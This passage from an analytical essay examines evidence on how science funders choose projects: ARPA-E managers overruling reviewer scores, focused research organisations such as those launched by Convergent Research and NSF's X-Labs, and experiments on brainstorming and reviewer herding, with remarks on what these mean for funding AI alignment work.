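Suppose that three reviewers give one proposal 4, 4 and 4, and another 5, 5 and 1. A funder that ranks by mean score prefers the first, which averages 4 against 3.67, while one that ranks by highest score prefers the second. In the regression with only the mean, the first proposal has an advantage of 6.5 percentage points. In the regression with the highest and lowest scores, the second has an advantage of 8.3 percentage points, because its highest score is one higher, which adds 16.1, and its lowest is three lower, which subtracts 7.8.

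This example has two enthusiasts and one critic, however. Advocates of individual discretion often have in mind a single enthusiast whom the other reviewers outvote, and the last row of the table is less encouraging about that case. A proposal with scores of 5, 2 and 2 has the same mean as one with scores of 3, 3 and 3. The divisive proposal gains 11.2 points for its higher top score and 3.3 for its lower bottom score, but loses 16.4 for its lower median, which leaves it about 2 points behind. On these estimates, managers readily ignored one critic but did not often side with one enthusiast against all the other reviewers.

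The calculation is rough, partly because many proposals had few reviews. When Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, the effect of the highest score in the last regression grew, so one enthusiastic reviewer may have helped a proposal more than my figures suggest. In the full sample, managers also tended to select proposals with more widely spread scores among those with the same mean, but this was no longer statistically significant in the smaller sample.

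Managers told Goldstein and Kearney that they often ignored the scores and read the reviewers' comments instead, so the researchers searched 3,561 reviews for fifteen words related to risk and novelty. Only "creative" predicted selection after controlling for the mean score. A proposal that every reviewer called creative was 38 percentage points more likely to be selected than a proposal with the same mean score that no reviewer called creative. If one reviewer out of three used the word, the difference was about 13 points.

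This result is tentative. The word appeared in only 2% of reviews (about 70), and testing fifteen words gives a fair chance of finding one that seems to matter. "Novel", "risky" and "innovative" had no clear effect after the same adjustment, although they describe what the agency was looking for at least as well. The evidence that managers overruled reviewers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they did so in favour of novelty. They may have promoted some projects because they added an approach missing from the portfolio.

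At ARPA-E, applications' scores for merit and impact predicted selection, while their scores for the team's qualifications and management plan had little or no relation to selection. This would matter for alignment funders, who may want to support a complexity theorist with a good idea but no record in the field. But ARPA-E's applicants had already shown some competence by passing the concept-paper stage, so the result does not mean that qualifications are unimportant.

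### How promoted projects turned out

Overruling reviewers is only useful if the resulting projects are worth funding. Goldstein and Kearney compared promoted projects with the other funded projects by counting publications, patent applications and signs of market uptake, such as private investment or a new company. They adjusted for the programme, the type of organisation and the size of the initial award. The table below shows approximate 95% confidence intervals in brackets, calculated from their standard errors.

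| Outcome | Share of all 165 projects | Difference if promoted on mean score, in percentage points | Difference if promoted on lowest score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 (−20 to +9) | −2.3 (−19 to +15) |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 (−20 to +25) | −14.0 (−27 to −1) |
| Market uptake | 32% | +3.1 (−14 to +20) | +0.8 (−14 to +16) |

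Projects promoted on mean score did about as well as the others, but the ranges are wide. Promoted projects could be anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 25 percentage points more likely to lead to a patent application.

Projects that at least one reviewer had marked down heavily are the exception. They were 14 percentage points less likely to produce a patent application. Perhaps those reviewers had noticed real technical problems that the managers were too ready to dismiss. The result could also be chance, since Goldstein and Kearney ran fifteen such comparisons, enough for one to look significant by accident.

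A more serious limit is that nobody could observe the high-scoring proposals that managers rejected, so the data fit two explanations. If managers spotted hidden weaknesses in those proposals, the high scorers they funded were better than typical high scorers, and promoted projects that performed as well were better than what the reviewers would have chosen. If managers instead rejected excellent proposals, the agency may have lost by giving them discretion.

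They also fit a third explanation, that neither reviewers nor managers could tell which projects would succeed. Goldstein and Kearney found no consistent relation between any of the scores and later outcomes. If scores do not predict outcomes among competent proposals, low-scoring projects will do as well as high-scoring ones however a funder picks them, and a lottery among the same proposals might have produced the same results.

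The study also ended too early to settle the main question. Even the oldest projects had started only about six years before, and new energy technology can take decades to reach the market. Enormous successes could be more common among promoted projects even if the average is the same, but 165 projects and a few years of data were not enough to tell.

The National Academies concluded that discretion had let ARPA-E fund riskier projects with no sign of worse short-term performance, and recommended that the agency keep that discretion. Using a different sample, they estimated that 49% of projects would have missed out on funding if the agency had funded the top scorers until the money ran out. Goldstein and Kearney did this analysis as consultants to the National Academies, so it isn't a second, independent confirmation. Neither worked for ARPA-E, but Kearney is an investor with a firm that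 supports some of the companies ARPA-E has funded.

But the same assessment cites two findings from elsewhere that support giving weight to scores. Among NIH grants, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer later patents, so reviewers' scores can contain useful information. In another study, employees whom managers had hired despite low scores on a job test left sooner than those with higher scores. Neither setting is much like ARPA-E, but the findings are a reason not to assume that an expert who overrules a score is usually right.

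### Start-ups with ARPA-E money

A later study, *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020), compared 25 young companies that received ARPA-E awards in 2010 with companies that ARPA-E had encouraged to apply and then rejected. Its dataset of 1,287 American clean-energy start-ups also included companies with grants from an ordinary office of the Department of Energy.

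From 2011 to 2014, the ARPA-E companies filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies, after allowing for age, type of technology, earlier patents and earlier investment. Matching the companies more closely gave a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times. Neither the rejected applicants nor the companies with grants from the ordinary office had any clear advantage over other start-ups, so the money alone seems unlikely to explain the difference.

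Business results were less impressive. ARPA-E companies did better than rejected applicants, but Goldstein and colleagues found no clear difference between them and other comparable start-ups in venture capital raised, survival, or the chance of being bought or listed on a stock exchange. With only 25 companies, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The estimated range for venture capital was 0.7 to 5.1 times what similar companies raised.

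The extra patents could reflect good selection, good management or both. More than half of the ARPA-E companies had a patent before their award, compared with 38% of the rejected companies. The researchers allowed for this, but managers may also have noticed promising features that do not appear in any database. Once a project was under way, managers could encourage the team to file patents, which ARPA-E likes to publicise, so a company could file more patents without inventing more.

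An alignment funder is likely to face the same difficulty with any measure it chooses. If a manager asks for quarterly benchmark results, the teams will probably produce them, but the funder will still not know whether the work makes AI systems safer.

### Managers who had discretion and rarely used it

Staff who are allowed to take risks may not take them. Under NSF's Small Grants for Exploratory Research scheme, which ran from 1990 to 2006, a programme officer could award up to $200,000 (later $400,000) for up to two years, based on a proposal a few pages long and without outside review. Applicants usually talked to the officer before writing, which helps to explain why 76% of proposals succeeded in 2005, more than three times the rate for externally reviewed proposals.

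Officers made 4,972 of these grants, worth $284 million in total. But Wagner and Alexander report in *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (2013) that a 2001 review found the scheme used only about 0.6% of the agency's operating budget, when the rules allowed 5%.

Wagner and Alexander suspect that NSF did not reward its staff for taking risks. A more innocent explanation is that staff disagreed about whether ordinary peer review was too cautious, and an officer who trusted it had little reason to bypass it. ARPA-E managers, by contrast, know when they arrive that the agency expects them to depart from reviewers' scores. They also leave after a few years, so they have less reason to protect a long record of safe choices.

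Pressure from above can have a similar effect. In 2002 Congress created another agency modelled on DARPA, called HSARPA, inside what became the Department of Homeland Security. HSARPA had broad formal powers, but the department controlled its budget and awards, and for most of its existence kept it to conventional projects of moderate risk.

Wagner and Alexander evaluated the NSF scheme under a contract with the agency, using interviews, citation data and a survey of more than 4,000 grant holders, 80% of whom replied. A quarter of respondents said an important reason for using the scheme was fear that a review panel would find their idea too risky, new, controversial or far from accepted thinking. About two-thirds had used their results in a regular proposal or planned to. Of those known to have submitted one, 73% had won a grant and 9% were still waiting for a decision. The scheme thus worked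 partly as staged funding, with a small award before a larger one.

Some of the projects were clearly worthwhile. In the early 1990s, one grant supported research on reading DNA by passing it through a tiny pore in a membrane, an idea that had not yet appeared in the peer-reviewed literature. The researchers showed that these pores could detect DNA and RNA and measure the strands' length. Other scientists built on the work to develop a new approach to sequencing.

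The overall success rate is harder to believe. Wagner and Alexander report transformative results from more than 10% of the grants. They take this as a sign that officers were still playing safe, because a truly risky scheme should succeed less often. At one point they equate this kind of success with the creation of new fields, but 10% of the grants would then mean about 500 new fields in 16 years. They identified their leading examples from what grant holders and NSF staff told them, then checked these against citations and other documents. This is a reasonable way to find good examples, but it cannot give a reliable rate, and the evaluation had no comparison group of ordinary grants. The figure for unused money is more reliable because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as transformative.

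### Clear targets and able managers

Goldstein, who supports ARPA-E, said that ARPA agencies focus on a mission and that there was no evidence the model would work well for funding science in general. The University of Cambridge published this statement with the start-up study.

The case for clear targets is strongest for steering and stopping projects. A manager can tell whether a battery has reached a given price, and can stop the project if it has no prospect of doing so. Without such a target, the manager has only an opinion about whether the work is going well. The case is weaker for choosing projects, because NSF's officers had no technical target and some of their grants still led to important work. In a field without clear targets, a funder could therefore let a manager choose projects and then leave the funded researchers alone.

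ARPA-E could have provided a better test, because it spends about a third of its money through open calls that accept proposals on any energy technology. Goldstein and Kearney left these calls out of their analysis because several managers shared the decisions, so their results apply only to programmes with a target.

Some alignment work could meet this condition. A manager could ask teams to prove a stated safety property for software of a given size, and a computer could check the proofs. A milestone for the theory of agents would be much harder to write. A theorist may spend a year discovering that a definition does not work, and a manager who insists on quarterly progress would probably get a series of minor theorems.

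The quality of the manager is at least as important, and there is less evidence about it. The National Academies found that the share of projects selected against the scores ranged from about 30% in some programmes to 91% in others, so managers either used their freedom very differently or faced very different sets of proposals. Goldstein and Kearney's results are averages over 33 programmes. A large agency can tolerate a few managers with poor judgment because others are spending money at the same time. An alignment funder with one programme would rely on one person's views in a field where experts disagree about which approaches have any chance. Hiring two managers with different views and separate budgets would reduce that risk, but it would also take two of the few people qualified to do the research away from it.

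Newer agencies may eventually provide better evidence. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose programmes include Safeguarded AI, on AI safety, gives its managers full discretion over the projects they support, according to ITPro's *What is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)?*. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, ARIA told a committee of MPs that it had "some really strong proof points" and had become able to fund bold and speculative work, but this is its own assessment. Grove (2026), in *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?*, was still asking in February 2026 how the agency could prove its worth. One £69 million project aims to treat brain disorders by building tools that interact with the brain's circuits, and it could be many years before anyone knows whether the manager chose well.

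## How focused research organisations are founded, run and closed

A programme manager can fund a project only if some university or company can carry it out. If none can, somebody has to build a new team, which is the purpose of a focused research organisation (FRO). The idea came out of conversations among researchers at MIT, most of whom were trying to map the brain. Adam Marblestone, a former MIT research scientist, and Anastasia Gamick founded the non-profit Convergent Research in 2021 to set up FROs and help run them. In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025) say they know of no other organisation dedicated to creating FROs. Most of the evidence about FROs therefore comes from Convergent's projects, and Convergent's staff wrote most of it.

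### Work that universities and companies leave undone

The founders' main example of what a better tool can do is DNA sequencing. Over two decades, the cost of reading a million letters of DNA fell from more than $5,000 to less than a penny, and biologists found many uses for sequencing that its developers had not expected.

Other fields lack an equivalent tool. Building one might take twenty engineers, chemists and programmers five years, which is too much for an ordinary university laboratory. University researchers also need publications, and much of the work, such as making an instrument reliable enough for strangers to use, doesn't produce any. A company could hire the team but would struggle to make money if it gave the results away. In *Focused Research Organizations*, Wu (2023) describes the missing processes, tools and datasets as neither profitable nor publishable.

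Recht, Reinhardt and Cabana (2026), in *Debate*, disagree about whether the US national laboratories could do this work without a new kind of organisation. Cabana argues that this work is already their mission. Recht and Reinhardt reply that the law limits the laboratories' spending on research of their own choosing to about 6% of their budgets, and that much of the rest goes to weapons, large facilities and specific projects. This is a good reason to doubt that a national laboratory could start something like an FRO today, but a weaker argument for new organisations, since Congress could raise the limit.

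### Finding a bottleneck, a founder and the money

Convergent usually starts by looking for a technical obstacle. Its staff ask scientists what they cannot measure or build, hold workshops and commission plans for whole fields. They discard any project that an existing institution could handle, and favour tools that many later inventions would depend on. They think there may be 100 to 200 suitable problems across science, but this is a guess. Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025) reaches a figure of about 100 by supposing that there are 20 crucial fields with a few bottlenecks each.

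Few scientists have a plan for an FRO ready, because they have little reason to spend months designing a $30 million organisation that nobody has offered to fund. Convergent has found that good ideas appear only once it offers a credible chance of funding. Founders also need skills that graduate schools rarely teach. According to Marblestone and colleagues, some struggled to make important decisions quickly, to release work before it felt perfect, or to manage a growing staff. Convergent now recommends executive coaches and early hires with industry experience.

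An FRO typically has 10 to 30 full-time employees and a budget of $20–50 million for three to seven years. At the middle of each range, that is $350,000 per employee per year, including equipment and overheads. Convergent Research tries to raise as much of the money as possible before launch, because an FRO that needs more halfway through may have to slow down while it looks for funders. Convergent's *About us* reports almost $400 million in funding since 2021, from more than 30 funders, for almost a dozen organisations. That is about $36 million each if there are eleven.

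The first British FROs launched about a year after the planned call for proposals. ARIA, the British agency that runs ARPA-style programmes, paid Convergent to look for FROs in its fields of interest. Convergent planned to invite proposals in spring 2025 and received nearly 100. It chose five founding teams for a six-month residency, where they turned their ideas into multi-year plans and prepared to pitch for full funding. ARIA (2026) announced that two FROs had launched in April 2026. Meridial will build tools for mapping connections in living brains, and Echo Labs will build scientific infrastructure for what Convergent Research (2026) calls "ecological intelligence".

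The launch came about a year after the call was due to open, and a new FRO still has to hire its team. The partners had hoped for at least one British FRO, so two was a good result, though only about one proposal in fifty led to a launch. Another of the five teams was working on hardware to help govern AI, but it did not launch.

### Running the team

Once an FRO has its money and staff, it can move quickly because everyone works full-time on one problem and the team doesn't need to write a new grant proposal for each step. It can also buy or borrow technology instead of inventing it. Forest Neurotech, which is developing devices to read and alter brain activity with ultrasound, obtained an existing ultrasound chip from Butterfly Network, and Marblestone and colleagues say this saved months of work. But they don't compare any FRO's speed with that of a university laboratory doing similar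 work, so the claim that FROs are faster is based on plausible reasoning and a few examples.

Convergent originally copied DARPA's practice of writing numerical milestones into contracts years in advance. This worked badly because teams learned which targets made sense as experiments failed. FROs now keep a fixed long-term aim and revise their near-term goals several times a year. They also set go/no-go points, when the team checks whether the basic premise still holds and may abandon the project. Day-to-day objectives can be as modest as hiring a laboratory manager or rerunning a set of samples.

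This flexibility makes an FRO harder to judge from outside, because a team that keeps revising its targets can nearly always meet them. Convergent is supposed to prevent this. Its staff sit on FROs' boards, hold teams to the most important milestones and can push for changes in leadership. But they also raise money for the teams and help them persuade funders to accept changes of plan. Like ARPA-E's managers, they are judged partly by the success of the projects they supervise.

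### Spin-out, handover or closure

An FRO has to plan from the start what will happen to its work when the money runs out. It may become a company or sell services. It may pass its tools to a permanent foundation or a public body, or a larger project may absorb them. The brain-mapping tools, for example, could become part of a national or international effort to map a whole brain. The team could also publish everything and close.

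The best choice depends on what the FRO has made. A dataset can remain useful for years without much attention, whereas software soon stops working if nobody maintains it. A company can pay for maintenance, but it then has a reason to charge for what the funders intended as a public good.

Marblestone and colleagues wrote in autumn 2025 that the first FROs were making this transition. They would count an FRO as a true success only if it changed how a whole field worked, and it will take years to tell which FROs have met that standard. They now ask each FRO to recruit a committee of experts to help its tools reach users.

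### What the organisations have delivered

Marblestone and colleagues list nine FROs with their missions and results. These five give a fair idea of the range:

| Organisation | What it planned | What it had delivered by autumn 2025 | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| E11 Bio | Cut the cost of mapping brain wiring a hundredfold | Methods for tracing nerve circuits using microscopy, coloured protein labels and machine learning | Convergent's account, with no figure for cost |
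| Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI) | Make protein measurement in single cells 100 times cheaper and more accurate | More than 27 times as many samples in one run, with better quality | PTI itself |
| Lean FRO | Build AI-enabled infrastructure for computer-checked mathematics | Software that leading mathematicians and AI companies use | Convergent's account, but outsiders can observe the use |
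| EvE Bio | Make a first open map of how existing drugs act in the body | The largest public dataset of interactions between approved small-molecule drugs and human receptor proteins | Convergent's account |
| Forest Neurotech | Read and alter human brain activity with ultrasound | The first images of human brain activity from an ultrasound chip | Convergent's account |

E11 Bio's result is the hardest to judge. Its new methods may be necessary for cheap brain mapping, but an outsider cannot tell whether costs have fallen twofold or fiftyfold without knowing the cost per map before and after the methods were introduced.

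PTI planned to cut costs a hundredfold, but it has reported how many samples it can analyse at once, not what each one costs. The saving depends on how much of the cost is instrument time. If instrument time made up 80% of the cost of each sample, analysing 27 at once would make each sample only a little over four times cheaper, because the other 20% would stay the same. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* nevertheless describes the result as a twenty-seven-fold reduction in cost. PTI's gain is impressive, but without cost figures nobody can say how close it has come to its target.

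The Lean FRO has the best evidence of use. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. According to Marblestone and colleagues, it helped Google DeepMind's systems reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and a system from Harmonic reach gold-medal standard in 2025. Those scores measure the companies' AI systems, but the fact that both companies chose Lean shows that people outside Convergent found it valuable.

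The FRO's own contribution is less clear. Convergent identified Lean as a promising existing platform before supporting its development, so some mathematicians and companies would presumably have used it anyway. We would need to know how much worse the software would have been without a full-time team. The case is still the most relevant one for alignment, because programmers can use the same kind of tool to prove that software meets a specification. It suggests that an FRO can improve a shared technical tool, though not that the tool would make AI systems safe.

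Independent evaluation has barely begun. According to the University of Glasgow's *Focused Research Organisations* (2025), Gemma Milne is leading a study of the first British cohort, using interviews and documents. The university announced the plans in December 2025 but had no findings then. Milne's team is partnering with Convergent's British arm, which should give it good access but makes it less independent. The study focuses on how the organisations start up and whether UK funding rules hinder them. It could explain why a founder gave up or why hiring took so long, but it is not designed to show whether FROs produce more than university laboratories with the same money.

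Marblestone and colleagues mention difficult changes of strategy and leadership, but name no FRO that failed or closed early. This is weak evidence about the eventual failure rate, because the first organisations are only just finishing. Convergent also has an interest in publicising its successes. If every FRO is still judged a success in ten years, we should suspect that Convergent chose safe projects or applied a generous standard.

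### The US government's version

NSF is now trying something similar on a much larger scale. It asked for advice on a programme called Tech Labs in December 2025 and launched it as X-Labs in May 2026, with up to $1.5 billion over ten years. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, had earlier proposed 25 independent research organisations under the X-Labs name. Its *How X-Labs can unleash AI-driven scientific breakthroughs* included a category for focused non-profits that build critical tools.

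NSF first gives each team up to $1.5 million for nine months of planning and early technical work, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. The teams it then selects get $10–50 million a year for two to three years, and may get the same again after another review. An X-Lab that passed every stage would receive between about $40 million and $300 million, so even the cheapest would cost nearly as much as Convergent's largest FROs. The $1.5 billion would pay for about five labs at the top of that range or 36 at the bottom.

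On 7 December 2026, NSF announced that it intended to give planning awards to seven teams working on scientific instruments. One is Theia Labs, a Convergent project to map proteins and sugars inside tissue, molecule by molecule. Instruments are the first of five topics, none of which is about AI alignment, and NSF was still opening calls for others in November.

Setting up these labs has also been slow. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), NSF originally expected to select teams in the first half of 2026. If the nine-month planning phase starts in December as scheduled, the first full awards will come in about September 2027, 21 months after NSF first asked for advice.

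Even a careful evaluation of X-Labs will be an imperfect test of the FRO model. NSF wants teams to develop technology to the point where private investors will take it over, whereas an FRO is meant to produce something that anyone can use. A lab could satisfy NSF by creating a successful company and keeping its best tools private. The staged design should still provide useful evidence, because NSF could compare teams that narrowly win full funding with teams that narrowly miss it, provided it records its scores and follows both groups.

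### Whether the goal can be specified in advance

The case for a focused research organisation depends on knowing what to build. Funders commit tens of millions of dollars to one team, which hires specialists for a particular job. If the team discovers in its second year that the goal is wrong, it may have the wrong people and equipment for a better one.

The founders' experience with milestones suggests that this condition is less strict than it sounds. Teams could keep the same goal even when they couldn't predict how they would reach it. For example, a brain-mapping team might replace its microscope or its chemical labels and still aim for cheaper maps.

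A fixed target can also be the wrong one. A brain map made at a hundredth of the price would be worthless if it had so many errors that nobody could follow a nerve through it, so E11 Bio's mission includes proofreading maps as well as making them. Nobody can specify in advance that other scientists will adopt a tool. Convergent has learned to treat adoption as a separate task, and seeks partners and users early.

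Outsiders cannot easily check how precise the goals are. Of the nine missions the founders list, only PTI's contains a number, although they give E11 Bio's hundredfold target elsewhere in the article. The other teams may have precise internal targets, but a mission such as inventing techniques to identify immune cells is broad enough that many different results could count as success.

NSF is relaxing the condition further. X-Labs teams draw up the milestones for their main award during the planning phase, so NSF picks the teams before their goals are final. In July, NSF had not yet written the criteria for judging those plans. In *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz 2026), Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, said he had long wondered whether funders could bet on teams instead of projects. He also said that optimisation assumes you know exactly what you want to build, which can make things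 fragile. Russell was explaining why NSF should try several ways of funding science, but the point about optimisation applies to a single organisation too.

This approach makes sense when a capable team needs a few months to refine a reasonably clear aim. It would help less in a field where researchers do not yet know what success looks like, so in alignment it suits a proof-checking tool better than a theory of agents.

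### One large bet or many small ones

An average Convergent FRO costs $36 million. Ignoring inflation, that would fund about 630 of NSF's old exploratory grants, which averaged about $57,000 and needed no outside review. Recht and Reinhardt criticise the national laboratories partly because, they say, funding correlates only weakly with research output. If that is right, it is also a reason to be wary of expensive FROs.

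Marblestone and colleagues reply that most science doesn't need an FRO and that FROs should not replace any existing type of institution. They want to use FROs only for problems that other institutions cannot solve. The comparison with 630 small grants is misleading for those problems, because 630 scientists working separately could not build one brain-mapping system. Convergent also wants to start some projects with just enough money to tackle the first difficulties, and raise the rest only if a full FRO looks practical, so that funders would lose less money on projects that fail.

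It is a good answer about which problems to choose, but it leaves open whether solving one is worth more than the smaller projects the same money could support, possibly in another field. Some of Convergent's funders, such as the Wellcome Trust, also pay for ordinary research, so at least part of the $400 million could have funded that instead.

X-Labs have made this dispute much sharper. Van Deelen (2026) reports in *NSF cuts hundreds of science program budgets by up to 30%* that one unit in mathematics and physical sciences lost 30% of its $260 million budget, or $78 million, and that its staff had to withdraw awards they had already recommended. Unnamed sources told *Science* they suspected NSF was freeing up money for X-Labs, which had no funding in that year's budget. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, called the programme a "terrible idea" in Physics World's *National Science Foundation's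 X-Labs initiative draws fire as 'terrible idea'*, objecting that the government was cutting basic research to pay for an experiment.

The Federation of American Scientists replies that X-Labs account for only about 2% of NSF's research budget, and that the money comes from the technology directorate, not the units that fund basic science. The Federation isn't neutral, since it worked with Convergent on a database of FRO proposals, but its critics' evidence is a suspicion from anonymous sources. Even if the Federation is right, the technology directorate could have spent the money on something else.

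Funders in a small field are less able to pay for both an FRO and other approaches. With $40 million, an alignment funder could found one FRO or employ 40 theorists for five years at $200,000 a year each. If the FRO failed, the funder might be left with some useful software and a group of experienced engineers, but it would have no money for any other approach. NSF can spread the same risk over dozens of teams. A smaller funder could reduce some of this risk by paying for several short planning phases and founding an FRO only if one produced a convincing plan. At NSF's rate of $1.5 million per team, five planning phases would cost $7.5 million and leave $32.5 million, still enough for an FRO of ordinary size.

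## How group discussion narrows the choice of ideas

A funder who can afford only one or two large speculative projects depends heavily on the judgment of whoever chooses them. In a sandpit, several mentors share that decision, which should help if they know different things. But a group can also fall into groupthink, where members settle on one view too early because they defer to each other, not because the evidence requires it.

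People blame groupthink for three separate problems. Some ideas never come up because only one person can talk at a time, some judgments change once people hear what others think, and some assumptions go unchallenged because everyone held them before the meeting. A funder needs to know which problem it has, because asking people to write their ideas down would help with unspoken ideas but not with shared assumptions.

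### Waiting to speak

Brainstorming became popular partly because Osborn claimed in 1957 that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Psychologists test this by comparing a group's ideas with the pooled ideas of the same number of people working alone, counting duplicates once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. The people working alone produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, which all used groups of two, found no difference.

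In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, 48 German schoolboys spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. Groups of four averaged 28 ideas, while sets of four boys working alone averaged a combined total of 74.5. The ideas were about equally original and feasible on average, so the boys working alone also had more good ones, with 9.5 per set compared with 2.5 per group.

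Another of their experiments identified waiting to speak as the main cause of the loss. Students sat in separate rooms, and a light showed when someone else was talking. When they had to stay silent until the light went off, four students produced about 38 to 46 ideas between them. When they could ignore the lights, they produced 103, almost as many as students who had no lights. The loss was just as large when the students could not hear one another, so listening to other people's ideas was not the problem. Lack of time was not the problem either, since talk filled only 73% of the session in ordinary groups. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later simulated the delays for people at computer terminals in *Production blocking and idea generation*, to test whether waiting interrupts thinking.

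Each condition in the lights experiment had only three groups, but later research confirmed the basic result. According to *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*, there is overwhelming evidence that groups produce fewer ideas, and fewer good ones.

Fear of being judged also reduced the number of ideas. Students who brainstormed alone averaged 47 ideas per topic, but only 26 if they believed that judges or classmates would assess them. This is a concern for sandpits, where mentors watch the participants all week and then rank their projects. But in another experiment, the threat of judges made little difference when students expected researchers to assess the group's output as a whole. Mentors might do less harm if they make clear that they are judging projects and not individuals.

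The loss is probably smaller in a sandpit than in these experiments, because a sandpit lasts five days, participants can make notes in the evening, and several small groups work at once. Participants also need to learn from each other, because the organisers want projects that combine knowledge no single person has, whereas the schoolboys in the experiments all knew roughly the same things about their topic. The experiments are most relevant to sessions with everyone in one room, since the gap widened as groups grew from five people to nine in a study cited by Diehl and Stroebe.

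Funders also care more about the quality of the best few ideas than about the number of ideas. If quality followed a normal distribution, we would expect the best of 75 ideas to be about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 28 to be about 2.0. Discarding more than half the ideas would therefore lower the expected quality of the best one only modestly. The loss would be larger if, as funders of speculative research hope, a few ideas were vastly better than the rest.

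### Seeing other people's scores

In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2021), Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues studied how reviewers respond to each other in two grant competitions run by an American medical school. Reviewers worked online and anonymously. After scoring a proposal, most saw a range of scores, such as 2–5, supposedly from other reviewers, and could then revise their own. The researchers had invented these ranges and assigned them largely at random. The experiments covered 97 proposals and 761 reviewer–proposal pairs.

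Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own cut theirs by about 0.75 points, on scales that ran to 8 or 9, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only about 0.43. Lane and colleagues conclude that sharing scores favours proposals with few weaknesses over those with a better balance of strengths and weaknesses. But they did not measure how risky the proposals were, so this is an inference.

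Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, doubts that bad news influences reviewers more than good news. A reviewer who has given the top score can only lower it, so Boudreau looked at middle scores, which can move either way. Among these, bad and good news had nearly equal effects (−0.62 and +0.56). But Lane and colleagues also compared each reviewer's responses to different proposals, again using only middle scores, and found that bad news had the larger effect (−0.91 against +0.51). On a rough calculation, that difference is a little too small to rule out chance. The evidence that reviewers move towards each other is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they lower scores more than they raise them.

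*Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, appears to analyse the first of the same two competitions, so its results are not a separate confirmation. Reviewers lowered 64% of very good scores but raised only 24% of very bad ones. This could be sensible if a very bad score means the reviewer has found a fatal flaw. Very highly cited reviewers changed their scores 24% less often than others, so the group's final scores ended up closer to theirs. Senior mentors at a sandpit could have a similar effect without intending it.

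Changing a score can be reasonable. Teplitskiy told Times Higher Education that taking other opinions into account is generally good (*Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'*). A reviewer who believed that several colleagues were equally well informed ought to move most of the way towards their scores. By that standard the reviewers were stubborn, since they changed only 47% of their scores in the first competition. But invented scores were enough to bring the reviewers closer together, so this kind of agreement is poor evidence that a group is right.

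The effect on funding is smaller than it first appears. Lane and colleagues calculated that 40% of the winning proposals would have lost their place after the revisions, using only the 160 cases in which the invented range happened to match the other reviewers' real average. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion changes the outcome for 10–13% of proposals. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 40% is a share of winners only. The outcome would have changed for 8 of all 33 proposals in the first competition (24%) and 4 of 39 in the second (10%), counting both the winners that lost their place and the proposals that replaced them. The second competition offered much larger grants and was more like an ordinary one.

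In a field closer to alignment, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether reviewers follow whoever speaks first. For 1,544 papers submitted to ICML, a large machine-learning conference, they asked either the most positive or the most negative reviewer to open the online discussion. The conference accepted 21% of papers when the most positive reviewer was asked to open and 25% when the most negative reviewer was. Herding would have produced the opposite pattern, though the difference could easily be chance. Scores still converged, but towards the average of the original reviews rather than the first speaker's score.

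These reviewers had all written a full review before the discussion began. Mentors at a sandpit may hear a colleague's opinion before they have formed their own. They also talk face to face, so they may feel more pressure to agree than reviewers who see only a range of numbers. But they hear their colleagues' reasons, which can help them correct a mistake.

Discussion can narrow opinions only if they differ beforehand. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among reviewers of European research fellowships and training grants even before their consensus meetings. Alignment experts disagree about basic questions, so discussion could narrow their opinions more.

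### Assumptions that everyone shares

Groups also tend to talk about what everyone already knows, partly because a fact that more people know has more chances to be mentioned. Suppose each of three mentors has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know during a meeting. A fact that all three know then has a 66% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows.

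Group discussion can lead to the wrong choice even if everyone is honest and open-minded. Imagine three mentors all know the same two good points about project A, and each knows a different good point about project B. Together they know three points for B and two for A, but each arrives preferring A, and the discussion will probably be mostly about A's strengths. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

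A week-long workshop should do better than a single meeting. If the 30% chance applied independently each day, a fact known to one mentor would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of coming up within five days. But teams begin to form around the middle of the week, so a fact that first comes up on Thursday evening may come too late.

More time does not help with an assumption that nobody in the room doubts. Suppose that every mentor takes for granted that future AI systems will be trained much as they are today. A proposal about some other kind of system would probably get low marks from each of them, even if they scored it privately and never spoke. Adding more mentors with the same assumption would not help much either, as a standard formula shows:

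effective number of opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With ten reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of reviewers is 1.8. With a hundred reviewers it is only 2.0, the same as for two reviewers whose errors are unrelated.

Sandpits have an advantage here because they recruit participants from outside the field. A complexity theorist may question an assumption that alignment researchers stopped questioning years ago. But the director and mentors choose the participants and recommend which projects to fund, so the outsider's question affects the outcome only if these insiders take it seriously.

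### One manager's taste or one team's plan

A programme manager avoids the compromises of a committee, and ARPA-E's managers readily funded proposals that one reviewer disliked. But every project in a programme reflects its manager's assumptions. A small alignment funder with one manager would also lack critics like those inside ARPA-E unless it brought in outsiders.

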